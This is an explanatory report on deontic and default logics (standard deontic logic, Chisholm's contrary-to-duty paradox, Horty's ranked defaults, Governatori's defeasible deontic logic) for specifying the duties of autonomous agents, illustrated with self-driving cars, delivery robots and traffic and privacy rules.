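# Logics of obligation and agency for specifying the duties and responsibility of autonomous agents

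## Why obligations need a logic of their own

Deontic logic studies what follows from obligations, permissions and prohibitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), scholars in the Islamic world had noticed by the tenth century, and European thinkers before the fourteenth, that these notions behave rather like necessity and possibility. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright turned the comparison into a symbolic system in 1951. Computer scientists later took up the subject to specify how a system should behave while allowing that it might not. The neighbouring logic of agency studies what an agent brings about by its own choices. Anyone who wants to specify the duties of a machine that acts without supervision, and to work out afterwards what it was responsible for, needs something from both fields.

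Take a self-driving car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, list four statements about it that sound alike:

- The car will change lanes.
- The car sees to it that it changes lanes.
- The car can change lanes.
- The car ought to change lanes.

Saying that a car will change lanes, can change lanes, sees to it that it changes lanes, or ought to change lanes means something different in each case, so a logic with only one way of writing these statements will get some of them wrong. A car that skids into the next lane on a wet patch will change lanes without seeing to it that it does. A car with a free lane beside it can change lanes but may never do so. A car that ought to change lanes because an ambulance is coming up behind may stay where it is. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas observed that most formal verification of self-driving cars used logics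 built for statements about what will or could happen.

### Formulas, models and machines

A formula is a sentence in symbols, with fixed rules for when it is true. If p stands for "the car changes lanes", then ¬p means that it does not. The formula p ∧ q means that both p and q hold, p ∨ q means that at least one holds, and p → q means that if p holds, so does q. The formula p → q counts as true whenever p is false, which will cause trouble below.

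A model is a mathematical structure that fixes which formulas are true. The models in this field usually contain many possible worlds, each one a complete way things could be, with links from each world to others. "Necessarily p", or □p, is true at a world if p is true at every world that the first world links to.

In a temporal logic, the links run forward in time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run of a system as an infinite sequence of states. G p means that p holds now and at every later state, F p means that p holds now or at some later state, and X p means that p holds at the next state. CTL* extends LTL to branching futures by adding "on every path" and "on some path", so an engineer can write that some path leads to a lane change while another does not.

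Model checking automatically tests whether a formula is true of a mathematical model of a system. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for inventing it. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, suggests that the success of model checking is one reason researchers returned to temporal logic as a language for norms.

When chance matters, engineers often use a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for where each action leads from each state, and a numerical reward for each step. For example, a car that tries to move right might succeed 98 times in 100 and skid otherwise. A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state, and a learning agent typically looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. None of these components marks an action as forbidden.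 A designer can attach a penalty to an action, but the policy with the highest expected total reward can still include it.

### Why "always" does not mean "ought"

The temporal operator G ("always") can't represent "ought", because G p implies p and agents sometimes violate their obligations. If engineers wrote "the car ought to stay in its lane" as G(stay), it would follow that the car is in its lane now. Once the car has drifted out, G(stay) and ¬stay contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The formulas would then support braking and accelerating equally well, so they would give the car no usable instruction after a violation.

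Governatori gives a legal example, a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian law. The act forbids an organisation to collect personal information without a court order. If the organisation does so anyway, it can make up for the offence by destroying the data before looking at them. The act also forbids collecting medical information unless the organisation has permission to collect personal information. Let A stand for collecting personal information. If G¬A expresses the prohibition, the remedy comes into force under the condition G¬A ∧ A, which can never be true, so the remedy never applies. Deontic logic usually defines "permitted" as "not obligatory not to". If G expresses obligation, this definition makes F express permission, so a permission to collect data becomes a prediction that someone will.

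Governatori concludes that temporal logic may be unsuitable for real norms. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that only his translation of the norms fails. They instead use LTL to specify which runs comply. A run is fully compliant if, at every state, either there is a court order or the organisation collects neither personal nor medical information. It is weakly compliant if the organisation collects personal information without an order at least once, destroys the information after every such collection, and never collects medical information without an order. All other runs are violations. Governatori's problem case was a run in which an organisation without an order collects both kinds of information and then destroys the personal information. This run satisfied all his formulas although the medical collection was illegal, and the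 new definitions correctly class it as a violation.

It is true that LTL can separate runs into good, tolerable and bad ones. But somebody first has to read the act and decide which runs are which, and the formulas record those decisions. None of the formulas expresses "the organisation is forbidden to collect medical data", so none can serve as a premise from which a further duty follows. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas similarly complain that a human designer has to supply each driving rule, such as "if there is oncoming traffic, change lanes".

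### Ideal worlds

The obvious repair is to keep the possible worlds but consider only ideal ones, where everything goes as the norms require. Standard deontic logic (SDL) does this with an operator O, where O p means "it ought to be that p". Each world is linked to a set of ideal worlds, and O p is true at a world if p is true in all its ideal worlds. A thing is permitted if it happens in at least one of them and forbidden if it happens in none. The actual world need not be among its own ideal worlds, so a violation, where O p and ¬p are both true, is no longer a contradiction.

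Two axioms do most of the work, and McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, give them under their usual names:

- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q)
- D: O p → ¬O¬p

Axiom K holds because, if every ideal world satisfies both p → q and p, every ideal world satisfies q. Axiom D, which replaces the principle that necessity implies truth, states that p and ¬p cannot both be obligatory. It rests on the assumption that each world has at least one ideal world. If both were obligatory, both would have to be true in that ideal world, which is impossible. SDL also has a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory. Few people defend this rule on its merits, but it keeps SDL within a well-understood family of logics.

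For a car with a single duty, this is enough to record that the car failed, but it is harder to specify what the car should do next.

### Chisholm's four sentences

An obligation that comes into force because another has been violated is a contrary-to-duty obligation. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a small story that contains one. Here it is with the most literal translation into SDL, where g means that Jones goes to help and t that he tells his neighbours he is coming:

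1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O g.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O¬t.
4. He does not go: ¬g.

The story makes sense, and each sentence adds something to the others, but the four formulas are inconsistent. By axiom K, sentence 2 gives O g → O t, which with sentence 1 yields O t, meaning that Jones ought to tell them. Sentences 3 and 4 yield O¬t, meaning that he ought not to tell them. Axiom D rules out having both.

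One can try to avoid this by writing both conditionals in the same form. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1 alone, because Jones goes in every ideal world and a conditional with a false antecedent is trivially true. If sentence 2 instead becomes g → O t, it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, for the same reason. Either way, a sentence that added information becomes redundant.

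Dropping axiom D does not help much either, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. O t and O¬t still follow, so Jones faces a dilemma that nobody finds in the story. And if all ideal worlds must contain both t and ¬t, there are no ideal worlds, so everything is trivially true in all of them and therefore obligatory. In a version about a broken promise, SDL also yields, with or without D, an odd duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

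The pattern also appears outside philosophy. In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum give a software example with three rules and a fact: there should be no error; if there is an error, there should be a warning; if there is no error, there should be no warning; and there is an error. Any fault-tolerant system needs rules like these. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), which uses Chisholm's set as a classroom exercise, points to the same structure in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

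### Two ways of detaching a duty

Detachment means drawing an unconditional obligation from a conditional norm once its condition is met. The contradiction in Jones's case arises because SDL permits two kinds of detachment. Factual detachment derives "it ought to be that q" from the norm "if p, it ought to be that q" and the fact that p, which gives Jones a duty not to tell. His duty to tell comes from deontic detachment, which draws the same conclusion from the same norm and the premise that p *ought* to be the case.

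Logicians have mostly responded by giving one of them up. Those who keep factual detachment hold that Jones would tell the neighbours in an ideal course of events, but that this is no guide to what he should do when he is staying at home. James Forrester's story of the gentle murderer is the objection to this view. Smith ought not to kill his mother; if he kills her, he ought to kill her gently; and he is going to kill her. Factual detachment implies that he has a duty to kill her gently, although he could still refrain from killing her. Because killing her gently entails killing her, SDL also implies that he has a duty to kill her.

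Those who keep deontic detachment write the conditional norm as a single unit, O(q | p), "q is obligatory given p". On Bengt Hansson's 1969 reading, this is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. Jones goes and sends a message in the best worlds overall, but sends none in the best worlds where he stays at home, so the four sentences are consistent. But then nobody can detach an obligation from the contrary-to-duty norm when the violation occurs, so the norm seems to have no use. A common compromise allows factual detachment once p is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. McNamara and Prakken point out that this does not cover Jones as Chisholm describes him, because he may have decided not to go while there is still time to set off. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, conclude that each kind of conditional operator captures only part of what "ought"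 means.

*On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) states the lesson many drew from the puzzle: what we ought to do depends on the best world we can reach from this one, rather than on a perfect world. A machine is in one respect easier to deal with than Jones, because a model of it specifies which states it can still reach.

### Conflicts and cheap obligations

Another well-known complaint against SDL is Ross's paradox. If a letter ought to be mailed, then SDL implies that it ought to be mailed or burned, because every world in which someone mails it is also a world in which someone mails or burns it. It looks as though a person could fulfil this derived duty by burning the letter. Meyer and colleagues regard this and most other paradoxes as harmless when one specifies a system, except those involving contrary-to-duty norms. That seems right for Ross's case, as long as one checks behaviour against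 the full set of duties. Burning the letter still violates the original duty, but a check against the derived duty alone would miss the violation.

Conflicts of duty are harder to dismiss. Someone who promises one friend to come to dinner and another to stay away seems to have two obligations that cannot both be met. Axiom D rules out such conflicts. For this reason, Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, consider the early systems unsuitable for analysing normative reasoning. They also call the "standard" in SDL's name a misnomer, because the field no longer treats SDL as the standard. In many conflicts, one duty plainly outweighs the other. A parent who has agreed to meet a friend for lunch and whose child starts choking should rush the child to hospital. SDL cannot express that the duty to the child is stronger, or that the lunch appointment was binding until the emergency.

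Default rules are meant to do this. Their conclusions hold unless a conflicting or stronger rule prevents them. They also bear on Chisholm's puzzle. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) avoids the contradiction by treating norms as constraints that other information can pre-empt. In *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), a rule yields an obligation only if what the rule demands is consistent with the facts.

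### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

"The junction ought to be clear" can be true without any particular car having a duty to clear it. SDL can express only impersonal obligations of this kind. A natural extension, which goes back to Alexius Meinong and Chisholm, adds an operator for "the agent brings it about that" and places O in front of it. On this account, an agent ought to do something if it ought to be that the agent does it. The extension can distinguish, for example, a duty not to light a candle from a duty to bring it about that the candle stays unlit. An agent with the second, stricter duty may have to stop other people from lighting it.

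The philosopher John Horty objected to this reduction with a case about gambling. Suppose an agent has $5. If it gambles, it ends up with either $10 or nothing, and if it does not, it keeps the $5. If more money is better, the best outcome is $10. The agent gambles in every world where that happens, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. But nobody would advise the agent that it ought to gamble, because it cannot choose to win. Some critics hold that other interpretations of O escape the objection, and others that similar cases arise where no agent is involved. Still, the case is awkward for anyone who wants to give duties to a machine, since a car that passes on a blind bend also relies on luck for the best outcome. "See to it that" (stit) operators address the problem by expressing what an agent's choice guarantees.

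A logic for the duties of autonomous agents therefore has to meet three requirements, which can be used to test the systems in the rest of this report. It must handle conflicts and exceptions, so that two opposing rules neither make everything obligatory nor leave the agent without an answer. It must identify whose duty it is and tie that duty to what the agent can control. It must also still work after a duty has been violated. According to the logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones, this means that the norms should stay consistent and independent of one another, and that the logic should yield both what would have been ideal and what the agent should do now, while keeping a record of the violation. A library's software needs all of this for an overdue book, because the borrower has broken the rule, owes a fine, and still has the book.

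## How ranked default rules settle conflicts of duty

John Horty, who raised the gambling case, also developed a way to handle conflicts of duty that starts from reasons instead of ideal worlds. A promise to deliver a parcel is a reason to deliver it, and a person in danger is a reason to stop and help. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) proposes that default rules supply such reasons, so a logic of default rules can explain how reasons support an action. According to Thomason's review of Horty's 2012 book (both also titled *Reasons as Defaults*), the logic goes back to the computer scientist Raymond Reiter. Horty adds a ranking of the rules.

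### Facts, rules and a ranking

A default theory consists of a set W of facts, a set D of default rules, and a priority order < on the rules. A default rule has the form X ⇒ Y, where X is the premise and Y is the conclusion. The double arrow distinguishes it from the ordinary conditional X → Y. "Rule 1 < rule 2" means that rule 2 is stronger.

In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty gives several reasons why one default rule might outrank another. The rule that penguins don't fly outranks the rule that birds fly because it is more specific. A rule can also rank higher because its source is more reliable, because whoever issued it has more authority, or because the agent has worked out that it should. Two rules may have no ranking between them, since some reasons are equally strong and others are too different to compare.

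A delivery robot has promised to bring a parcel by noon. On the way it meets a person in danger, and it cannot both help and be on time.

- Facts: promise, danger, ¬(deliver ∧ rescue)
- Rule 1: promise ⇒ deliver
- Rule 2: danger ⇒ rescue

A scenario is any subset of the rules, meaning the ones that the agent has settled on. With two rules there are four scenarios, and the theory has to pick out the right one. It does so by sorting the rules relative to each scenario S:

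- *Triggered* rules are those whose premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the rules in S.
- *Conflicted* rules are those whose conclusion contradicts the facts together with the conclusions of the rules in S.
- *Defeated* rules are those that face a stronger triggered rule with a contrary conclusion.
- *Binding* rules are triggered, and neither conflicted nor defeated.

The premises of the triggered rules are the agent's reasons, and the premises of the binding rules are its good reasons. A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it, so an agent that has settled on one has no grounds for adding or dropping a rule.

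In Horty's slides, a stronger rule defeats a weaker one only if its conclusion by itself contradicts the weaker rule's conclusion, as "flies" contradicts "does not fly". "Deliver" and "rescue" conflict only because of a fact about the robot's situation, so under this definition rule 2 could outrank rule 1 and still fail to defeat it. The robot needs the definition in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), which lets the stronger rule's conclusion and the facts together contradict the weaker rule's conclusion.

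Both rules are triggered in all four scenarios, because the facts already contain both premises. The rest of the calculation looks like this:

| Scenario | Conflicted | Binding if rule 2 outranks rule 1 | Binding if neither outranks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Rule 2 | Rules 1 and 2 |
| Rule 1 | Rule 2 | None | Rule 1 (stable) |
| Rule 2 | Rule 1 | Rule 2 (stable) | Rule 2 (stable) |
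| Rules 1 and 2 | Both | None | None |

If rule 2 is stronger, rule 1 is defeated in every scenario, and the only stable scenario contains rule 2 alone. The scenario with both rules fails because "deliver" and "rescue" together contradict the facts, and a contradiction implies the negation of every conclusion.

A proper scenario S generates an extension, which is the set of everything that follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in S:

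E = Th(W ∪ Conc(S))

Here Conc(S) is the set of conclusions and Th is logical closure. The robot's extension contains "rescue" and therefore "¬deliver". So the robot ought to rescue the person and ought not to deliver on time.

Stability is almost enough to make a scenario proper, but Horty also requires that the reasoning be grounded in the facts. If there are no facts and the only rule is "stop ⇒ stop", the scenario containing this rule is stable because the rule's conclusion triggers the rule itself, but nothing else supports stopping.

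Some theories have no proper scenario at all. Suppose a weak, unconditional rule requires a robot to broadcast its position, and a stronger rule requires it not to broadcast if it broadcasts. If the robot adopts the weak rule, it triggers the strong one, which defeats the weak one. If it drops the weak rule, nothing triggers the strong one, and the weak rule becomes binding again. Horty mentions restricting the rules that people may write, changing the definition, or accepting that some theories have no proper scenario. If we accept this and define an obligation as whatever every extension contains, then everything is trivially obligatory in a theory with no extensions. A designer would have to check for such loops before giving the rules to a machine.

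### When neither rule outranks the other

Without a ranking, the robot has two proper scenarios and two extensions. One extension contains "deliver" and "¬rescue", and the other contains "rescue" and "¬deliver". Obligations can be derived from these extensions in two ways.

On the conflict account, an ought holds if at least one extension supports it. The robot ought to deliver and ought to rescue, so it faces a genuine dilemma. It has no duty to do both, because no extension contains "deliver ∧ rescue". Axiom D therefore fails, and so does the step from two separate obligations to an obligation to fulfil both. Without that step, the conflict does not make everything obligatory.

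On the disjunctive account, an ought holds only if every extension supports it. The robot then has neither a duty to deliver nor a duty to rescue, but it does have a duty to deliver or rescue. Driving off to recharge would violate it. (In their summary of Horty, Baum and colleagues give the two definitions the other way round.)

Knoks and Streit, in *Beyond reasons and obligations*, choose the disjunctive account because it commits them to less. For a machine, the choice seems to depend on how the obligations will be used. Of the two, only the conflict account keeps the duty to deliver, which matters if the robot rescues the person and someone later asks whether it still owed the customer anything. But the conflict account can't supply a consistent set of constraints if the robot needs one to plan with.

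Neither account determines which action to take. Horty thinks it sensible to choose one proper scenario arbitrarily, but says that this is hard to turn into a definition of what follows from a theory. The agent that Baum and colleagues propose selects one at random when it finds several proper scenarios. Thomason raises a related worry that if an agent has several coherent plans, some may be better than others, and the parts they share may not add up to a plan. On the disjunctive account, "deliver or rescue" correctly describes the robot's duty, but the robot must decide which to do before it can act.

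Accepting whatever all extensions have in common also raises a difficulty for what the agent believes about the world before it acts. In one of Horty's examples, a commander wants to advance if the enemy has retreated. One spy reports that the enemy is retreating over the mountains and only pretending to retreat along the river. Another reports the opposite. Each report yields a different extension, and both contain "the enemy is retreating". But the spies contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, and the commander may reasonably wonder whether both are.

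Logicians call a conclusion floating when each extension supports it by a different route. Accepting one sometimes seems reasonable. For example, a man born in Holland with a Norwegian name is presumably Dutch or Norwegian, and if people of both nationalities tend to skate, he probably skates. Horty leaves open how to tell when a floating conclusion should be accepted. A robot whose two sensors disagree would face the same problem.

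### New facts and excluded rules

With default rules, adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. This is how default rules handle exceptions. If the robot knows only that it has made a promise, rule 1 is binding and the robot ought to deliver. Suppose it then learns that someone is in danger and that it can't both help and deliver. If rule 2 is stronger, the duty to deliver disappears. Nobody has to rewrite rule 1 as "deliver unless someone is in danger, or the road is closed, or ...".

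A stronger rule overrides a weaker one only when the agent can't follow both. Baum and colleagues give the example of a simulated agent carrying a package over a narrow bridge. One rule requires it to wait if someone is on the bridge, and a stronger rule requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. If one person is on the bridge and another is drowning, both rules are binding when the agent can wait and also carry out the rescue, but only the rescue rule is binding when it can't do both. Baum and colleagues derive these results by hand from the definitions and leave the evaluation of the agent to later work.

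A reason can also be defeated without a stronger opposing rule. Horty gives the example of an object that looks red. If a reliable friend says that it isn't red, the observer has a stronger reason for the opposite conclusion. If it turns out instead that the observer has taken a drug that makes everything look red, the object's appearance is no longer evidence that it is red, but the observer has no reason to think it is some other colour.

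Similarly, in a case about duty that Horty takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school provides a good education, but sending the boy there would undermine public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests. The promise removes the concern for public education from the decision rather than adding another reason to choose the school.

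Horty represents this with a predicate Out, where Out(r) means that rule r is excluded, and he changes one definition: an excluded rule cannot be triggered. Colin's promise then works through a rule that puts "Out" on any consideration unrelated to his son's welfare. For the robot, one could add two rules:

- Rule 3: medics ⇒ Out(rule 2)
- Rule 4: medics leaving ⇒ Out(rule 3)

Each new fact now changes the result, assuming throughout that rule 2 outranks rule 1 and that the robot can't do both:

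| Facts about the scene | Proper scenario | The robot ought to |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Rule 1 | Deliver |
| Promise, danger | Rule 2 | Rescue |
| Promise, danger, medics | Rules 1 and 3 | Deliver |
| Promise, danger, medics, medics leaving | Rules 2 and 4 | Rescue |

Horty argues that excluding a reason is different from giving it a priority so low that it has no weight. Several philosophers have proposed treating exclusion that way, and Horty himself once developed a theory along these lines. In his counterexample, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel orders the soldier to ignore the major. The soldier should now obey the captain. But if the colonel's order worked by reducing the major's authority to nothing, the captain's lower authority would have to vanish too, and neither order would count.

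In other cases, excluding a reason should also exclude weaker ones. If an expert says that a mathematician is too unreliable to trust, nobody should rely on a colleague who is even less reliable. Horty handles this by adding to the theory the fact that if a rule is excluded, so is every weaker rule. A designer therefore has to decide which kind of exclusion each application needs.

Exclusion also creates a risk because, in Horty's theory, a weak rule can exclude a strong one. A minor rule about keeping to the timetable could switch off the duty to rescue. Horty accepts this in general but recognizes that it would be undesirable in an army. He tentatively suggests extending the strong rule's conclusion to "rescue, and this rule is not out". This doesn't quite work on the definitions above. If the robot adopts the weak rule, the strong rule is out, so it cannot be triggered and cannot defeat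 the weak rule. The scenario with only the weak rule is therefore also stable. A separate rule that concludes ¬Out(rule 2) and outranks the weak rule does protect the duty to rescue.

### Rules about which rule is stronger

So far the ranking has been fixed in advance. But people argue about priorities too, and Horty lets default rules have conclusions such as "rule 1 < rule 2". Suppose that the courier firm puts deliveries first, while the city's safety code puts rescues first. Leaving exclusion aside, the robot then has these further rules, none of which has a condition:

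- Rule F (the firm's policy): rule 2 < rule 1
- Rule C (the city's code): rule 1 < rule 2
- Rule L (law over policy): rule F < rule C

The theory also needs facts stating that priority is a strict order. If rule A outranks rule B, then B does not outrank A. If A outranks B and B outranks rule C, then A outranks C.

Each scenario now supports its own ranking, and a scenario is proper if it passes the earlier test under the ranking it supports. The only proper scenario here contains rules L, C and 2. Rule L makes the city's code stronger than the firm's policy. The code therefore defeats the policy, rule 2 outranks rule 1, and the robot ought to rescue. Without rule L, there would be two proper scenarios again, because the robot would have no way to choose between the firm and the city.

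This makes it possible to write down and check why a duty takes precedence, but the designer still has to supply some ranking outright. Somebody has to put in rule L, and if another authority disputed it, the robot would need a rule about that dispute too.

### Do facts become duties?

A more basic objection is that the approach works only for the simplest default theories and fails for conditional obligations. An extension contains the facts as well as the conclusions of the rules. If everything in the extension ought to be the case, every fact becomes an obligation. The robot's extension contains "danger", so the approach implies that a person ought to be in danger. A theory without facts avoids this problem, but then nothing can trigger a conditional duty such as rule 2.

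Obligations that merely restate the facts are less harmless after a violation. Suppose that nobody was in danger and the robot was simply late. The facts "promise" and "¬deliver" trigger both of the rules, "promise ⇒ deliver" and "¬deliver ⇒ apologise". The first rule is conflicted because its conclusion contradicts a fact, and no priority could change that. The only proper scenario contains the second rule, and its extension is the closure of "promise", "¬deliver" and "apologise".

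The theory correctly implies that the robot ought to apologise, and the contradiction in Chisholm's story doesn't arise. But the duty to deliver has disappeared, and the theory now implies that the robot ought not to deliver on time, so its failure to do so counts as compliance instead of a violation.

A defender can reply that the extension describes what the robot should do from now on, and that it is too late to deliver by noon. This seems fair for guiding the robot, but anyone who wants to know afterwards whether it did wrong would need a separate record of the duty it violated.

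Conditional obligations have the same problem in another form. Knoks and Streit use a familiar definition: Y ought to be the case given X if Y ought to be the case once X is added to the facts. This gives sensible answers for most rules. But adding X makes it a fact, so X always ought to be the case given X. For example, given that the robot hits a pedestrian, it ought to be the case that it hits a pedestrian. Hansson's account of conditional obligation has the same result, but the problem is less serious there because his account doesn't allow factual detachment.

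There are several possible repairs:

- One can count only the conclusions of the rules as obligations and leave the facts out. The robot then has no duty that people be in danger. But it also loses the derived duty not to deliver on time in the rescue case, because that duty depended on the fact that it couldn't do both.
- One can count whatever follows from the facts and the rules together but not from the facts alone. This restores the derived duty. Unfortunately, "a person is in danger and the robot rescues them" also passes the test, so it ought to be the case that someone is in danger and gets rescued.
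- One can put the deontic operator inside the rules, as in "promise ⇒ O deliver" and "¬deliver ⇒ O apologise". The facts then stay facts. For the late robot, the extension contains O deliver, ¬deliver and O apologise, so it records both the violation and the remedy.

Critics who raise the objection favour the last repair, which amounts to ordinary default reasoning in the language of standard deontic logic (SDL). It handles the late robot much better than Horty's version. But if O obeys the usual axioms, the repair also brings back SDL's odd duty both to keep a promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

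Others have kept working with default rules. Kendrick (2024) proposes a solution to the "if p, ought p" problem that is based on default logic. Cariani's *Default Premise Semantics* combines defaults with a standard linguistic theory to explain conditionals about goals, such as "If Lila hopes to go to Harlem, she has to cross a state line". So the objection is much stronger against deriving duties directly from an extension than against using default rules at all.

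### Three rules at once, and reasons that add up

The simple definition of defeat can go wrong when there are three rules. Suppose a robot has these rules, from weakest to strongest: text the customer about a delay, keep its radio off to save the battery, and call an ambulance by radio. The battery rule conflicts with the other two, which are compatible with each other. The robot should both text and call, since the radio has to be on for the call anyway.

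Horty's basic definitions yield only the call. The battery rule defeats the texting rule because it is triggered, is stronger, and has a contrary conclusion. This holds even though the ambulance rule has already defeated the battery rule.

Knoks and Streit avoid this with a procedure based on work by Gerhard Brewka. It starts with the strongest reason and works downwards, adding each reason that is consistent with the facts and the reasons already chosen. The robot first adopts the ambulance rule, then skips the battery rule, then adopts the texting rule. Where some reasons are unranked, they repeat the procedure for every complete ranking that respects the partial one. Each ranking produces a scenario, and an ought has to follow from every scenario.

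Knoks and Streit also extend the theory to actions that are admirable but go beyond duty. In their example, Alice and Bob are trapped in a collapsing building. A bystander can save either of them without being harmed but would lose both legs by saving both. Knoks and Streit divide reasons into those that require an action and those that merely justify not doing what another reason requires. The dangers to Alice and Bob are requiring reasons, and the loss of the bystander's legs is a justifying reason. The bystander therefore *must* save at least one of them, *ought* to save both, and *may* keep their legs. Horty's original theory has only one kind of ought, so it cannot distinguish what the bystander must do from what they ought to do.

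Neither version adds reasons together. Suppose a passer-by asks the robot for help with a heavy bag, and the rule about helping is slightly stronger than the rule about keeping a delivery promise. The parcel also contains food that will spoil, and the customer has already waited twice. These two facts trigger separate rules in favour of delivering, each also weaker than the rule about helping. Most people would say that the three reasons for delivering together outweigh the request for help. In the theory, the helping rule defeats each of them separately, however many there are. Knoks and Streit set this issue aside because it never matters in the cases they discuss.

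A designer can write an extra rule whose premise combines the three facts and rank it above the rule about helping. This works for a few reasons, but ten reasons have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each might need its own place in the ranking. Numerical weights would be more compact, but the designer would then have to compare reasons that the partial order can leave uncompared.

The theory also does not explain where the rules come from. Thomason points out that legislators can draft them for a body of regulations, but that an individual has to learn them, and that nobody has a good account of how. Because the rules allow exceptions, the learner has to tell whether a counterexample is evidence against a rule or just an exception to it. Baum and colleagues propose that a learning agent acquire its rules and their ranking from a judge who corrects it case by case.

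The rules also don't specify who has to act. "Rescue" is a proposition that the robot's designers read as "the robot rescues the person", and Knoks and Streit deliberately switch between what ought to be and what someone ought to do. A rule's conclusion could just as easily be "the robot wins its bet", which brings back the gambling problem that Horty himself raised.

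## Encoding written rules with exceptions and remedies

Traffic codes, statutes and company policies already contain exceptions and penalties, which an engineer must preserve when translating them into logic. Guido Governatori and colleagues developed defeasible deontic logic largely for such texts. Like Horty's defaults, it has rules with exceptions and a ranking of those rules. But it keeps obligations separate from facts, and a prover derives one conclusion at a time instead of looking for sets of rules that an agent could adopt together.

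### The parts of a theory

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) illustrates the difficulty of encoding exceptions with two traffic rules. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right at one if it is safe. A human reader knows that turning right is a way of proceeding, but a formal version has to include this fact. Otherwise the two rules concern different actions, and the permission is not an exception to the prohibition. The formal version also has to specify what is unsafe, for example moving within a metre of another object.

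Definitions like these are constitutive rules, which make one thing count as another. Regulative rules impose obligations and prohibitions or grant permissions. A theory in defeasible deontic logic can contain both sorts, and it has these components:

- *Facts* describe the situation.
- *Strict rules*, A → B, have no exceptions. For example, a motorbike is a vehicle.
- *Defeasible rules*, A ⇒ B, yield their conclusion unless something prevents it.
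- *Defeaters*, A ⤳ B, can block the opposite of B but can't establish B.
- The *superiority relation* ranks rules that have opposite conclusions.

Suppose motorbikes may normally edge filter, meaning they may ride past slow traffic along the side of the road. A defeater for riders without the right licence blocks the conclusion that they may do this, but a further rule is needed to conclude that they are forbidden to.

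Neufeld writes a permission as a defeater, so it removes a prohibition without concluding anything in its place. Other encodings use rules that conclude a permission, which is useful when a later rule depends on someone having permission, as the medical information clause does in Governatori's privacy act.

### Deriving a permission to overtake

Rule 140 of the Queensland road rules forbids a driver to overtake a vehicle unless the driver has a clear view of any approaching traffic and can safely overtake. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues encode it as a prohibition and a stronger permission in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022). The version below adds a definition from the same road rules, under which a vehicle includes a bicycle. The subscripts C, O and P mark rules that define a term,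 impose an obligation and grant a permission, respectively.

- Rule D: bicycle →<sub>C</sub> vehicle
- Rule R: vehicle ⇒<sub>O</sub> ¬overtake
- Rule E: clear view, safe ⇒<sub>P</sub> overtake
- Ranking: rule E outranks rule R

To prove a conclusion defeasibly, the prover needs an applicable rule for it, meaning a rule whose premises it has already proved. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must either be inapplicable, because the prover has shown that it can't prove one of the premises, or be weaker than an applicable rule for the conclusion being proved. The opposite must also not follow from facts and strict rules alone. The prover marks a conclusion that meets these conditions with +∂ and one that fails them with −∂. It uses +Δ and −Δ to mark whether a conclusion follows from facts and strict rules alone.

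Suppose the car is behind a bicycle, has a clear view and can overtake safely. The derivation then runs as follows:

1. "Bicycle", "clear view" and "safe" are facts, so the prover has them from the start.
2. Rule D applies and yields "vehicle".
3. Rule R now applies and supports the prohibition. But rule E applies too, supports the opposite and is stronger, so the prohibition gets −∂.
4. Rule E supports the permission. Its only opponent, rule R, is weaker, so the permission gets +∂.

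If we remove the fact "safe", nothing else in the theory yields it, so it gets −∂ and rule E no longer applies. No applicable rule now conflicts with rule R, so the car must not overtake. The prohibition holds when the car lacks evidence that overtaking is safe, even if it has no evidence that overtaking is dangerous. This seems the right default for a machine with imperfect sensors.

If the designer forgets to rank the two rules, the prover derives neither the prohibition nor the permission. For similar reasons, the commander whose two spies contradict each other would not conclude that the enemy is retreating. Withholding both conclusions keeps the theory consistent, but an agent with two equally strong opposing duties gets no answer. Horty's disjunctive account at least implies that the delivery robot ought to deliver or rescue.

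According to Neufeld, a prover such as SPINdle can compute the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the theory. Default logic, by contrast, has to identify proper scenarios among all the subsets of the rules, and twenty rules have more than a million subsets. The faster reasoning depends on a simple language in which rules conclude only single statements or their negations, so the logic can't express an obligation to "deliver or rescue". The prover also doesn't infer that two differently named actions exclude each other, so Neufeld adds constraints stating that an agent who takes one action takes none of the others.

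### Remedies and records of violations

Governatori and his co-author Antonino Rotolo use the symbol ⊗ to attach a remedy to a duty. The privacy act might contain this rule:

no court order ⇒<sub>O</sub> ¬collect ⊗ destroy

To derive the duty to destroy the information, the prover must prove that the rule applies, that the duty not to collect the information is in force, and that the organisation has violated that duty. A third link could require the organisation to tell the people affected if it fails to destroy their information.

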